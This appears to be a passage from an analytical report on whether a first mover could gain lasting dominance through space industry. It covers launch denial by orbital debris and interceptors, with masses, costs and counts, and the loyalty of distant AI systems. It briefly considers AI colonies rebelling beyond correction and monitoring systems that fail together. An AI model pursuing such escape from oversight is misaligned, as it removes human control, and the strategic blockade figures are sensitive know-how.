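Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) treats low orbit as a shell filled evenly with identical fragments, which a rocket crosses once. The expected number of fatal hits is

E[C] = n × σ × v × T

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ the rocket's cross-section, v the speed of the fragments relative to the rocket and T the time it spends in the shell. The chance of losing the rocket is

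1 − e^(−E[C])

The present risk to a rocket can be estimated from the risk to satellites. A typical satellite that could not dodge debris would suffer a fatal hit about once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. Forethought assumes that the satellite has a cross-section of one square metre, and that a rocket has a cross-section of 100 square metres but crosses the shell in about 500 seconds. E[C] is then about 5 × 10^−7, or one lost rocket in two million. The risk is this small because a rocket is exposed to the debris for only minutes, rather than the years a satellite spends in orbit.

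Collisions also create fragments, which can cause further collisions. A runaway cascade of this kind is called Kessler syndrome. In Forethought's simplest model, the number of objects in orbit, N, changes each year by

L − λN + βN²

where L is the number launched, λ the share that leaves orbit and β a measure of how readily collisions make new fragments. If 5 per cent leave each year and β is one in a million, the number runs away once it passes 50,000, even if launches stop. Launching more than about 625 objects a year would eventually bring that about, and around 3,000 went up in 2024. If 12 per cent left each year instead, the number would settle at around 35,000. Whether a cascade happens therefore depends heavily on how well operators dispose of old satellites. Forethought's "wild guess" is a 25 per cent chance by the end of the century.

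Even a very bad debris cascade would not stop a rival from reaching space. Forethought's pessimistic case assumes that far more mass is in orbit than today and that collisions grind it all into pieces between a millimetre and a centimetre across. It puts the danger at 500,000 times today's level, or 0.25 expected collisions per launch (E[C]). About 22 per cent of rockets would fail, and each successful launch would cost 28 per cent more. This would set a rival back by about a third of an industrial doubling, or four months if its industry doubled every year.

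Satellites would suffer far more in the same conditions. Each would face fatal hits at a rate of about 100 a year, so it would last a few days on average. An actor that set off a cascade by destroying large satellites would disable everyone's missile-warning and inspection systems, including its own, but rivals could still launch.

### Putting debris in orbit on purpose

An actor could instead launch fine material that is already the most dangerous size. Forethought assumes grains a millimetre wide, each of which destroys any rocket it hits, and derives

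E[C] = 1.7 × 10^−7 × M

where M is the mass in kilograms. At ten expected hits, a rival would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance that one got through. At 100, no realistic number would be enough.

Forethought's published masses are ten times too small. The formula gives 5.9 × 10^8 kilograms for 100 expected hits, or 590,000 tons, but Forethought converts this to 58,000 tons. The same error affects its launch counts and costs.

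| | 10 hits, published | 10 hits, corrected | 100 hits, published | 100 hits, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass in tons | 6,000 | 59,000 | 58,000 | 590,000 |
| Starship launches at 150 tons each | 40 | 390 | not given | 3,900 |
| Cost at $1,000 per kilogram | $6 billion | $59 billion | $60 billion | $590 billion |
| Cost after 15 years of falling prices | $180 million | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $12 billion |

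The last row assumes that prices fall to 2 per cent of today's, though the published figures in that row correspond to 3 per cent. At the present rate of about 2,800 tons a year, all the world's rockets would need 21 years to lift 59,000 tons.

A smaller error makes the mass estimate too high. The model requires the fragments' speed relative to the rocket, about 10 kilometres a second, which amounts to 5,000 kilometres over 500 seconds. The calculation uses only the 1,000 kilometres that the rocket itself travels, so the mass needed is a fifth of the mass from the first correction. With both corrections, ten expected hits require about 12,000 tons and 100 require about 120,000, roughly twice the published figures.

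The assumption that every grain is fatal matters more than either slip. Forethought estimates that the metal walls of a rocket's tanks are about 5 millimetres thick. Its equation for plain aluminium implies that 4 millimetres would stop a one-millimetre grain at 10 kilometres a second. Most such grains would therefore crater a tank wall without piercing it, though other parts of a rocket are thinner. Larger grains would get through, but a grain twice as wide weighs eight times as much, so each ton contains an eighth as many. Forethought expects the real requirement to be 10 to 1,000 times its worst-case figure.

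A Whipple shield, which the International Space Station already uses, would help further. It has a thin outer sheet with a gap between it and the main wall. A fast fragment shatters on the sheet and hits the wall as a cloud spread over about 100 times the area. Stopping a fragment one centimetre wide would then take a wall about 0.8 centimetres thick, compared with 4.6 without the sheet. (Forethought gives 0.66, but its calculation leaves out the fragment's mass.) Covering a rocket the size of a Falcon 9 with 4.6 centimetres of aluminium would add as much as 75 tons to a vehicle that weighs 30 tons empty. A 0.8-centimetre covering would weigh about 13 tons, and the tank walls already provide much of that.

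A shield that stopped 99 of every 100 fragments would reduce the expected hits on a rocket from 100 to one, so 37 per cent of rockets would get through. The blocker would also have to keep replacing its debris, because grains of this size fall out of a 500-kilometre orbit within days to months.

### Leaving first, or blocking from the Moon

Debris would also stop the blocker's own rockets, so creating it makes sense only for an actor that no longer needs to launch. Forethought, borrowing a term from the philosopher Toby Ord, says such an actor would need a *totipotent* craft, one that needs no help from Earth and could, given time, do whatever the people who stayed behind could. The word comes from biology, where a totipotent cell can grow into a whole organism. Totipotence is a stricter test than breakout, because an industry past breakout may still rely on operators on Earth.

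The actor might send out a totipotent craft first and then fill Earth orbit with debris launched from the ground. Hundreds of debris flights would be impossible to hide, and other states could attack the launch sites. They could also rush their own craft through before orbit filled up. Even craft that were not totipotent would be enough if they could stop or delay the first one. An actor strong enough to defeat all this resistance could probably dominate Earth directly and would gain little from the debris.

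The actor could instead build a self-sufficient base on the Moon first, perhaps under an innocent pretext, and then block Earth orbit from there. Governments on Earth would find the base harder to attack, and launching a kilogram off the Moon takes less than a tenth of the energy needed to put it into low Earth orbit from the ground. But a load launched from the Moon swings past Earth and back out unless something slows it down. Braking in the upper atmosphere would take 10 to 20 passes, or three to six months, and loose sand would mostly burn up or stay in an elongated orbit. Steerable carriers could brake this way, but their number would then limit the blockade, just as the number of rockets limits a blockade launched from Earth. Forethought concludes that the lunar version is much less practical.

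### Interceptors in orbit

Interceptors could stop a rival's rockets while letting the blocker's own through. Kokotajlo has argued that Earth's gravity well favours whoever is already above it, because a rocket has to climb for several minutes in plain view, while a weapon in orbit only has to meet it. In missile defence, according to Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, satellites detect the launch and pass on the missile's path, and an interceptor, "essentially a big bullet", fires itself at the target.

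The usual reply is that a rival could overwhelm a global grid of interceptors by launching many rockets from one place. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute points out in Aviation Week that interceptors in low orbit are always moving, so only a few are within range of a given launch site at any moment.

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, worked out how many interceptors the United States would need against various missile forces. Their model amounts roughly to

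number in orbit = m × 4 × sin(latitude) × (R ÷ r)²

where m is the number of missiles launched together, R the radius of Earth and r the distance an interceptor can cover in time. The latitude is the highest one that the grid has to protect. To find r, the assessor subtracts the defender's reaction time from the missile's burn time, multiplies the result by the interceptor's speed and adds the radius of the launch area.

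The table uses a reaction time of 30 seconds, a latitude of 43 degrees and a speed of 4 kilometres a second, which Stein and colleagues consider the most feasible speed. The last two rows extend the model to space launches.

| Target | Burn time in seconds | Interceptors in orbit for each one in range |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-burning missile | 100 | 1,400 |
| Missile in China's densest silo field | 190 | 250 |
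| Small space launcher converted from a mobile missile | 186 | 280 |
| Heavy space rocket | about 500 | 31 |

Heavy space rockets are much easier targets than missiles because they burn for longer. Defending against just four fast-burning missiles takes about 5,600 interceptors, but about 180 of those interceptors would be in range of a heavy rocket. Interceptors may also get a second chance at cargo bound for the Moon, since it may wait in low orbit for refuelling. They would then need sensors that can find a target with its engines off.

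The saturation reply is therefore strong for missiles and weaker for heavy rockets. China made only 19 launches in the second quarter of 2025, so it could not overwhelm 180 interceptors with cargo rockets alone and would need decoys. Stein and colleagues suggest that small research rockets and cheap unarmed missiles could imitate the heat of a real launch and use up interceptors. A grid that reacted within 15 seconds would be easier to fool, because nobody would have time to check the target, and it might also hit peaceful launches by mistake. Taking the number of interceptors straight from a missile-defence study greatly overstates what a launch blockade requires. An assumed burn time of two or three minutes is a sign of this error.

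Keeping the grid in place may be harder than building it. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so the owner has to replace a fifth of them every year. Russia and China have tested missiles that destroy satellites. A 1990 Lawrence Livermore laboratory study, cited by Stein and colleagues, estimated that small ground-launched weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over interceptors that could not defend themselves. Rivals could also station explosives near the interceptors. At the extreme, a nuclear weapon set off in low orbit would damage satellites of every kind.

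### Golden Dome

The United States is already paying companies to develop orbital interceptors for Golden Dome, the missile-defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports the plan that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, set out in September. The first stage, due in 2028, would combine existing systems to defend against rogue states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, would add new technology, including lasers or other directed-energy weapons.

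Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of interceptor components or links to sensors, and flight tests are to begin in 2027. The Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. It will order a full constellation only if Guetlein's office judges one feasible.

Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20. The two figures probably describe different systems, since the Budget Office's estimate is for one that would carry out all of Trump's order. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that senators writing the defence budget want an independent estimate and would add $9.4 billion for 2027. Guetlein warned in August that uncertain funding had put the programme at risk, but his deputy said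 in November that it was proceeding on money already committed. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026) reports that the White House has asked Congress to allow another $5 billion under a stopgap budget.

A production contract would be stronger evidence than a successful test, and its most important detail would be how many interceptors the Space Force ordered. A few hundred would do little against missiles, but 300 would keep about ten in range of any heavy rocket.

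### Lasers and launch sites

Saturation would work less well against a laser in orbit because the laser could fire repeatedly, so decoys would delay it without using up ammunition. But the laser would have to hold its beam on a moving rocket long enough to burn through, and clouds would protect the rocket for the first few kilometres. In a 2010 test, an American laser aboard a Boeing 747 destroyed a missile while its engines were still burning, but no one has put a laser that powerful in orbit.

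For now, lasers help a first mover's rivals more than the first mover. According to Stein and colleagues, Russia had given its Peresvet laser, which dazzles spy satellites, to at least five mobile missile divisions by 2019. China has fixed laser sites and has probably developed a mobile laser. These weapons could also damage interceptors' sensors, and a laser on the ground is easier to power, cool and repair than one in orbit.

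A first mover could also attack rockets before they leave the ground, which requires no constellation. Forethought did not model strikes or sabotage against launch sites, but it warns that they could be far more effective than debris. Launch sites are few, fixed and hard to hide. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Golden Dome Will Help Create Space Superiority*, a US Space Force officer says that the best answer to a threat in space is sometimes to deal with it on the ground, for example with a bomber.

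Sabotaging a single launch pad would only delay a country that had several. When a rocket exploded on SpaceX's pad at Cape Canaveral in September 2016, the pad was out of use for 15 months, but the company was flying again from California in under five. With a doubling time of one year, a five-month halt would set growth back by less than half a doubling. Repeated strikes on every site could keep a rival from launching for years, but they would be open war, and until breakout the attacker's own launch sites would be just as exposed. Solid-fuel rockets on trucks are harder to find and destroy, though they carry little cargo.

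### Pulling up the ladder

The United States is the country best placed to attempt any of this. In a Forethought podcast of 10 November 2026, Tom Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discuss an estimate that Starship could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity. The figure is plausible. One Starship flight a day would lift about 36,500 tons a year, while the world outside SpaceX launches about 300, so the American share would be just over 99 per cent. If the rest of the world launched ten times as much, the American share would fall to about 92 per cent.

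A dominant share of launch capacity slows rivals without force, though it does not stop them from launching. At 300 tons a year to orbit, the rest of the world could land about 30 tons of cargo on the Moon each year, so it would need more than three years to deliver a single 100-ton seed.

Parrack and Davidson ask whether the United States could go further and "pull up the ladder" by locking its rivals out of space. They consider how rivals might fight back by jamming, hacking, firing lasers from the ground and striking launch sites. Jamming and hacking could work without destroying anything. An interceptor has to receive its orders within seconds, so even a brief loss of communications while a rival's rockets were climbing could let them through.

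Whether a first mover could block other launches also depends on nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear-armed state could respond to an attack on its rockets by threatening the attacker's cities. Interceptors might remove that threat, but this would take far more of them than stopping space launches would. A fleet of 5,600 interceptors would have about 180 in range of a heavy rocket, but only about 23 in range of the densest Chinese silo field, which has 110 silos. The United States could therefore become able to stop China's space launches long before it could stop China's missiles, and until then it would be blockading a country that could still destroy American cities.

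Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to block launches but not use it. One reason to think so is the gap between stopping rockets and stopping missiles. This restraint is less likely if China pulls ahead in industry on Earth, because the United States would then have more to gain from a blockade. China has to plan for what American weapons can do, whatever American leaders intend, so it may strengthen its lasers and anti-satellite weapons.

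### Worked example: a blockade with gaps

Country A has a one-year lead, and both countries expect their industries to double every year. A keeps 1,860 interceptors in orbit, with about 60 of them in range of country B's launch site. Each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting its target. B is about to launch 20 cargo rockets at once.

If B launches only the rockets, A can fire three interceptors at each. The chance that all three miss is 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. A's share of the final total then rises from 67 per cent to about 99.

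If B also launches 60 decoys that A cannot tell from the cargo rockets, the 60 interceptors destroy about 42 of the 80 targets, and 9 or 10 cargo rockets get through. B loses about one doubling, and A's share is 81 per cent. If B's lasers also disable half the interceptors in range before the launch, about 15 cargo rockets get through and A's share is 73 per cent, only six percentage points more than it would have won without a blockade.

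These results assume that the rockets carry interchangeable cargo, so that if half of it lands, B can start at half the planned size. If each rocket carried a different essential machine, losing one could leave B with no working seed. B could guard against that by sending several smaller seeds, each complete, but these would take longer to reach full closure.

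## Judging whether the dominance would be permanent

The sixth premise is that the winner's dominance lasts. An assessor has to judge separately whether the winner could hold the solar system, reach other stars before anyone else, and keep its own agents loyal over great distances and long periods. A company might control every solar collector around the Sun and still lose control of its first colony at another star to the machines it sent there.

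"Permanent" needs a number before anyone can test it. If the chance of losing control is h each year, the chance of keeping it for t years is

e^(−h × t)

If the winner's risk of losing its dominance is one in a thousand each year, it has a 90 per cent chance of staying dominant for a century, a 37 per cent chance for a thousand years and almost no chance for ten thousand. The annual risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million for the winner to have an even chance of staying dominant for a million years.

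Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) discusses the common objection that the effects of anything people do now will "wash out" over a long enough time. The objection is right if a dominant actor's yearly risk of losing control stays constant, however small it is. But if the risk is one in a thousand a year during the first century and halves every century after that, the chance of never losing control is about 82 per cent. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the actor could keep making its position safer. An assessment that calls an outcome "locked in" without giving a period has not addressed this question.

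### Holding the solar system

A lead in technology ends when technology reaches its limits, because the leader stops improving and everyone else catches up, but a lead in resources can outlast that point. This is why Forethought thinks expansion into space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose two countries have equal sunlight and materials, but one is nine times as productive and so makes 90 per cent of their combined output. Once both have the best technology that physics allows, each makes half. If the leader had instead used its lead to take 90 per cent of the sunlight, it would still make 90 per cent of the output after its rival had matched its technology.

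Stealing technology therefore matters less once someone has taken the resources, because a stolen design does not give the thief control of the collectors already in place. Stolen command codes would, because anyone who can issue valid orders can control a swarm run by software.

Even without the codes, rebels who steer and repair a Dyson swarm could gain leverage over its owner by threatening to stop. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), which discusses a paper by the astronomer Brian Lacki, points out that a swarm needs constant maintenance and that its collectors can start colliding once their guidance fails.

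A winning bloc might also split. Davidson suggests that AI might let its members make binding commitments never to split, but each member would have to trust the system that enforced the commitment. People living in space would make a split more likely. *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance* expects permanent settlements to need their own local governments, and uses the history of colonisation to consider what form these might take. Many past colonies broke away. Spain held most of its mainland American empire for about 300 years, then lost it in under 20. A space industry with no residents would avoid this added risk.

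If the dominant actor later split, the rivals it had overtaken would not necessarily benefit. If an actor with 90 per cent of the sunlight broke in half, each half would still have 4.5 times as much as a rival with 10 per cent.

### Reaching other stars first

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. Electromagnetic launchers powered by a complete Dyson swarm would fire the probes, which would carry rockets only for braking. On arrival, each probe would build its own Dyson swarm and launch more probes, and within two or three generations they would reach nearly every star in the galaxy.

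| Braking rocket | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies in reach | Launch time with 30-gram replicators | Launch time with 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The times assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's light into power and that the launchers lose half of that power. A swarm that caught only a thousandth of the light would take a thousand times as long, so six hours would become about eight months. These times include only collecting the energy for the launches, not the journeys themselves, which would take billions of years to the farthest galaxies.

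The 30-gram replicator is the most speculative part. Armstrong and Sandberg justify it by analogy with an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grow into an oak. Their upper limit for its mass, 500 tons, comes from a detailed 1980 design that would take 500 years to copy itself.

They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. At 99 per cent of light speed, a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so they plan on sending 40 to each galaxy. The number needed grows exponentially with dust density, so ten times as much dust would raise it to hundreds of trillions for the farthest galaxies. If the fission rocket were half as efficient, a probe would weigh about 9,600 tons instead of 35.

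Nearby stars are much easier to reach, and they matter more in a contest between rivals who both start from Earth. A 500-ton replicator with fission rockets, sent at a tenth of light speed, would weigh about 6,300 tons at launch. Nine years of humanity's present energy use would be enough to launch it if the launcher wasted half the energy. An actor with a tiny fraction of the leader's energy could therefore send a replicator to another star, though the journey to the nearest one would take over 40 years.

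The leader could overtake a rival. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds that if two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's launches, the one with more resources wins every target, because it can send the same probes to the same places and give each one more energy.

An actor with a modest majority of the Sun's light could in this way claim nearly all of the distant stars. Suppose one actor has 60 per cent of the energy and the other has 40, and the weaker actor's probes travel at 87 per cent of light speed. The stronger actor's probes then travel at about 92 per cent. They reach a star 1,000 light years away 64 years sooner, but they reach the nearest star, 4.25 light years away, only about three months sooner. For the nearest stars, a small head start can matter more than a larger share of the energy.

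The weaker group's best hope is to surprise the stronger one by launching secretly or sending fewer, faster probes to a few good targets. If both groups reached the highest speed that dust and radiation allow, extra energy would give no further advantage and the outcome would depend on luck.

The weaker group could also settle nearby stars first and use their energy for a faster launch. In Sandberg's example, a group with 80 per cent of the solar system's resources reaches a star 200 light years away in 240 years. The other group would need 361 years to go there directly, but only 214 if it gathers resources from nearby stars on the way. This assumes that it can use new resources immediately. Sandberg warns that a long delay would defeat the strategy and cites an estimate of 40 years to put a star system to use. With that delay, the weaker group would arrive 14 years after its rival instead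 of 26 years before it, though the strategy could still work over longer distances.

Launching first doesn't guarantee arriving first either. A probe sent to the nearest star at a tenth of light speed would arrive after 42.5 years, but one sent 20 years later at twice that speed would arrive more than a year earlier than the first.

Dominance is complete only if nobody can escape it. Because the universe is expanding, a group that leaves fast enough for a distant galaxy can get beyond the reach of any pursuer. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that to prevent this, a ruler would have to send "police probes" to most of the reachable universe before anyone else got there. The alternative is to control every launch from the solar system.

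### Attack and defence between stars

Arriving first brings a lasting advantage only if settlers can keep what they take. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could in principle hold them indefinitely. Owners could still trade or give systems away, but those transfers would depend heavily on who owned what at the start.

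The writer who divided the contest for the future into three stages estimates that defenders have an advantage of about five to one, perhaps as much as 20 to one. At five to one, a defender would need a fifth of its swarm's output to withstand an attacker using all the output of an equal swarm. These ratios are based on personal judgement, not on a model or measurement.

A defender in another star system has several advantages over a distant attacker. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago. Its weapons take at least another century to arrive, and it then waits a century more to learn what they did. The defender has a star's energy and nearby materials for repairs. It can also surround itself with debris that absorbs the first shots and gives warning of the rest.

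Conquest is harder than destruction because an invader has to stop at the target. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) presents the argument that invasion ships must carry fuel for braking and spend energy accelerating that fuel. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, stopping a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light takes a fusion rocket of about 20 kilograms or a fission rocket of 31 tons. Defenders could also burn their resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader with a loss. Sandberg considers this threat credible and so assumes, without showing it, that nobody can profitably seize a settled system.

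New colonies, however, are weak. The first arrivals might have only a few years before rivals came, but might need perhaps 20 to build a basic swarm. Even established swarms may be vulnerable, since large, thin collectors cannot dodge quickly. A laser beam arrives without warning, and a projectile launched from the nearest star at 99 per cent of light speed would arrive about 16 days after the light from its launch. The projectile would not need to slow down if the attacker wanted only to destroy the target.

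Defence dominance would not make every owner safe, because a large enough attacker could still win. If defence has a five-to-one advantage, a rival with a single star could hold off an equal, but not an actor that sent the full output of six similar systems against it. At 20 to one, the attacker would need 21 systems. A first mover with thousands of stars could therefore overrun small rivals even if defence were easier. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* notes that its author is not a physicist and may be wrong on specifics, and the rest of the debate calls for similar caution.

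### What a race among settlers would waste

If nobody controls the expansion, competition for stars may determine what kind of settlers succeed. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) assumes that the first to land at a star keeps it, that nobody can enforce claims to empty stars, and that colonies vary in what they want. Settlers travel in short hops, and each colony grows for a while before launching "seeds" towards the next stars.

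After many generations, the colonies at the front descend from whichever settlers moved fastest. These colonies put their resources into launching seeds, and on average only one seed per colony survives to found another colony. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up and do not stay to build anything lasting. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, because the settlers leave behind resources that take too long to exploit.

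In this case, the original winner would lose without being defeated. Its descendants would cover the galaxy, but competition would have replaced its goals with a drive for speed.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that selection needs many generations, and if probes fly directly to their destinations, only one or two may separate the first launch from the last colony. In Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), the blogger Carl Shulman imagines "Locusts", who only want to expand, racing "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the stars with happy lives. He argues that the Eudaimonians' goal is little harder to achieve, because settlers can expand first and enjoy the resources later.

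Sandberg's calculations also find little waste, because launching probes uses a tiny part of the resources they can reach. The exceptions are races through heavy dust and races at the speed limit, where groups might launch huge numbers of probes that each have a small chance of winning. But settlers who had lost contact could no longer agree on rules, and early conflict might use up resources that would be worth far more in the distant future. In Hanson (2008), the outcome likewise depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. A single ruler could avoid the race as long as its colonies stayed loyal.

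### Keeping distant agents loyal

In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky says that one weak point in his case for this century's importance is the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years. He calls his main treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" and says it relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later developed the argument with Lukas Finnveden and Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022).

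Human institutions change partly because leaders die, successors disagree and written instructions are vague. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AI could avoid all three problems. It could store its goals in detail, along with complete AI systems that understood them, and restore the stored systems if later versions seemed to have changed. They conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their conclusion assumes that the AI systems start with the intended goals and that the institution is strong enough to resist outsiders.

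Copying errors are the easiest problem to solve. Suppose a record of the goals is a trillion bits long, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would accumulate about a million errors a year. If the institution kept seven copies and corrected them every year by majority vote, it could expect one uncorrected error in about 30 billion years.

The calculation works only if errors affect each copy independently. A design flaw, a computer virus or a corrupt insider could change all seven at once. Perfect copies would also preserve any mistake in the original goals. Even an accurate record would need interpretation. People could consult an archived AI system about what its makers wanted in the situations they knew, but its answers about a world unlike theirs would be new judgements. In a 1998 mailing-list message, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*,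 Hanson said it was unclear how much self-replicating colonists would mutate. It is also unclear how much AI systems would change if they kept learning.

Distance slows correction. Suppose headquarters is on Earth and the swarm is at Mercury's distance from the Sun. A signal takes between 5 and 11.5 minutes each way, so a report of disobedience can get a reply within 23 minutes. An industry that doubles every year grows by only 0.003 per cent in that time.

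If a colony at the nearest star rebels, the news takes 4.25 years to reach Earth, and a reply takes another 4.25 years. By then, a colony that doubles in size every year is about 360 times as large. If headquarters sends ships at half the speed of light instead of a message, they arrive 12.75 years after the revolt, when the colony's industry is nearly 7,000 times as large. For AI systems that think a thousand times faster than people, a 23-minute wait is like 16 days, and an 8.5-year wait is like 8,500 years.

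Headquarters could therefore police the solar system by radio, but it would have to ensure the loyalty of an interstellar colony before launch. It might send several AI systems to watch one another, but if they all had the same training, they might all fail in the same way.

### Evidence that could bear on permanence

History can inform estimates for decades or centuries but not for millions of years. If something has lasted n years without failing, one can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its annual risk of failure is below about 3 ÷ n. A thousand years of survival therefore shows only that the risk is below 0.3 per cent a year, and an even chance of lasting a million years requires a risk more than 4,000 times lower than that. The historical record also makes institutions look more durable than they are, because people study the ones that survived.

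Astronomy provides only weak evidence about whether expansion can last. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies, but nobody has seen any. A survey that Hanson cites found that none of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had as much as 1 per cent of its light blocked by local matter. These results could mean that lasting expansion is hard, but they could also mean that other civilisations are rare or that their probes stay quiet.

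Some of the engineering assumptions can be tested. Better counts of large dust grains would show how fast probes could travel and how many an expansion would need. Laboratories can test whether AI systems keep their goals through copying, retraining and years of unsupervised work, and whether different systems fail together. Failure in these tests would be strong evidence against permanence, but success would be weaker evidence for it, because the tests would cover only a few years and would not include rivals using a star's resources to try to break the system.

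No available test can show whether attack or defence would have the advantage around other stars, or how a goal would survive a million years of reinterpretation. An assessor should therefore give the sixth premise a separate probability for each period, such as a century, a thousand years and a million years, and label the million-year figure as a judgement.

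## Detecting a hidden industrial build-up in space

Rivals can respond to a build-up only after they notice it, so each year it goes unnoticed adds a year to the leader's head start. If industry doubles annually, five years of concealment would give the leader a 97 per cent share of industry against a single rival.

Governments already do some of the necessary monitoring, called *space situational awareness*, which means tracking objects in space and working out what they are and what they are doing. An assessor can follow a build-up through five stages. The evidence is strongest at launch and weakens after that.

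| Stage | Instruments | Who runs them | What they can show in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation on the ground | Commercial imagery, licence applications, company filings, spying | Companies, regulators, intelligence services | New factories and launch pads, but rarely what a machine is for |
| Launch | Infrared warning satellites | The United States, Russia, China | Almost every launch to orbit |
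| Path after launch | Radar, telescopes, radio receivers | Armed forces, companies, amateurs | Most objects up to geostationary orbit, few beyond it |
| Activity at the destination | Lunar orbiters, asteroid surveys | Space agencies, observatories | Equipment on the Moon, large asteroids, few small ones |
| Purpose | Cargo lists, visits, spying | No shared body | Very little |

### From the factory to orbit

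The earliest evidence would probably be paperwork. American companies have to apply for launch licences and radio frequencies, and those that sell shares to the public have to tell investors their plans. SpaceX described its planned lunar factories in an investor filing. States publish much less about their military programmes, so outsiders depend more on spies and satellite photographs. Commercial satellites photograph most of Earth's land every day and can show a new factory hall, but not what the machines inside it do. The most informative sign would be a test factory that runs without people, because no sensible developer would launch a self-replicating plant without trying one on Earth first.

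A launch is much harder to hide than a build-up in space. The United States, Russia and China operate infrared satellites to warn of missile attacks, and these can detect the hot exhaust of a large rocket within about a minute. They do not show what the rocket carries, though a government could inspect payloads as a condition of launch. Counting launches still puts an upper limit on how much equipment could have reached the Moon, because landing one 100-ton seed there takes about 1,000 tons in low orbit.

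Ground radars can track objects about 10 centimetres wide in low orbit, and each object orbits the Earth in about an hour and a half. Coverage is good but incomplete. Albon (2025), in *Space Force eyes commercial tech to fill low Earth orbit sensing gaps*, reports that the US Space Force asked companies for help with tracking in May 2025.

### Beyond geostationary orbit

Geostationary satellites are about 36,000 kilometres up, and the Moon is more than ten times as far away. A telescope on Earth receives about 110 times less sunlight from an object at the Moon's distance than from the same object in geostationary orbit. A radar echo is about 13,000 times weaker, because the signal spreads out both on the way there and on the way back.

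The volume to search is also far larger. Albon (2026), in *AFRL Plans to Award $30M for Cislunar Operations Project*, puts the region out to the Moon and beyond at 1,728 times the volume inside geostationary orbit. According to Aerospace America, the Sun's glare often hides objects there from telescopes on the ground and in Earth orbit. The far side of the Moon is never visible from Earth.

Losing sight of an object is a bigger problem near the Moon than near Earth. A few sightings of a satellite near Earth are usually enough to predict when it will next pass overhead. According to Advanced Space's *What is Oracle?*, the Moon's gravity undermines the assumptions behind such predictions, so a tracker that loses an object for several days may not know where to look for it.

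Major General Stephen Purdy, who buys advanced systems for the Space Force, said in October 2026 that "we really don't see what's going on" in cislunar space. Traffic there is still light, however. Breaking Defense's *With eyes on future NASA moon base, Space Force launches cislunar acquisition* (2026) put the number of active satellites in the region at about ten in April.

Oracle-M, the first American satellite built to track objects near the Moon, was ready early in the year but had no rocket to launch it. Aviation Week's *Space Force Readying Launch Of AFRL Cislunar SSA Satellite* (2026) reports that the Space Force had put the satellite in storage and then grounded its intended launcher, Vulcan, after a booster fault. Oracle-M is now due to fly on another company's rocket in mid-2027, according to Aviation Week's *AFRL Cislunar Space Tracking Prototype Due To Launch In Mid-’27* (2026).

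A second satellite, Oracle Prime, is also expected to launch in 2027. It will go to a point between Earth and the Moon where their gravitational pulls roughly balance, and will search for objects without being told where to look. Its planned life is two years, much of which it will spend getting there. *US Space Force Declares Far Side of the Moon a "Warfighting Domain"* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a further plan, still under study, for five reconnaissance satellites that would pass behind the Moon by 2029.

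These programmes do not aim to measure industrial growth. In *U.S. officials* (Novelly, 2026), a US Space Command official describes the command's task near the Moon as identifying threats to NASA and to companies. A list of spacecraft and their paths would help with that, but a factory would appear on it as a single object whether it made one ton of equipment a year or a thousand.

Radio monitoring could help show how much a plant relies on human operators. A plant that people operate from Earth needs a steady stream of commands, and large dishes can pick up its replies. If the plant grows while its radio traffic falls, it is probably running with less human help. The owner could hide the change by sending meaningless data, or avoid interception by using narrow laser beams.

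### Finding a factory by its heat

Almost all the energy a factory uses ends up as heat, so a plant in space that uses one gigawatt must radiate about one gigawatt. An asteroid does the same with the sunlight it absorbs. At Earth's distance from the Sun, an asteroid D metres wide gives off

P = (1 − a) × 1,361 × π × (D ÷ 2)²

watts, where a is the share of sunlight it reflects. For a dark asteroid one kilometre wide, P is about one gigawatt. The completeness of asteroid catalogues is therefore a rough guide to how well astronomers can find something that warm.

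*The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (Deienno, Denneau and colleagues, 2024) estimates that astronomers have found about 88 per cent of near-Earth asteroids about a kilometre or larger. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 found and about 50 still undiscovered, which would be 95 per cent found.

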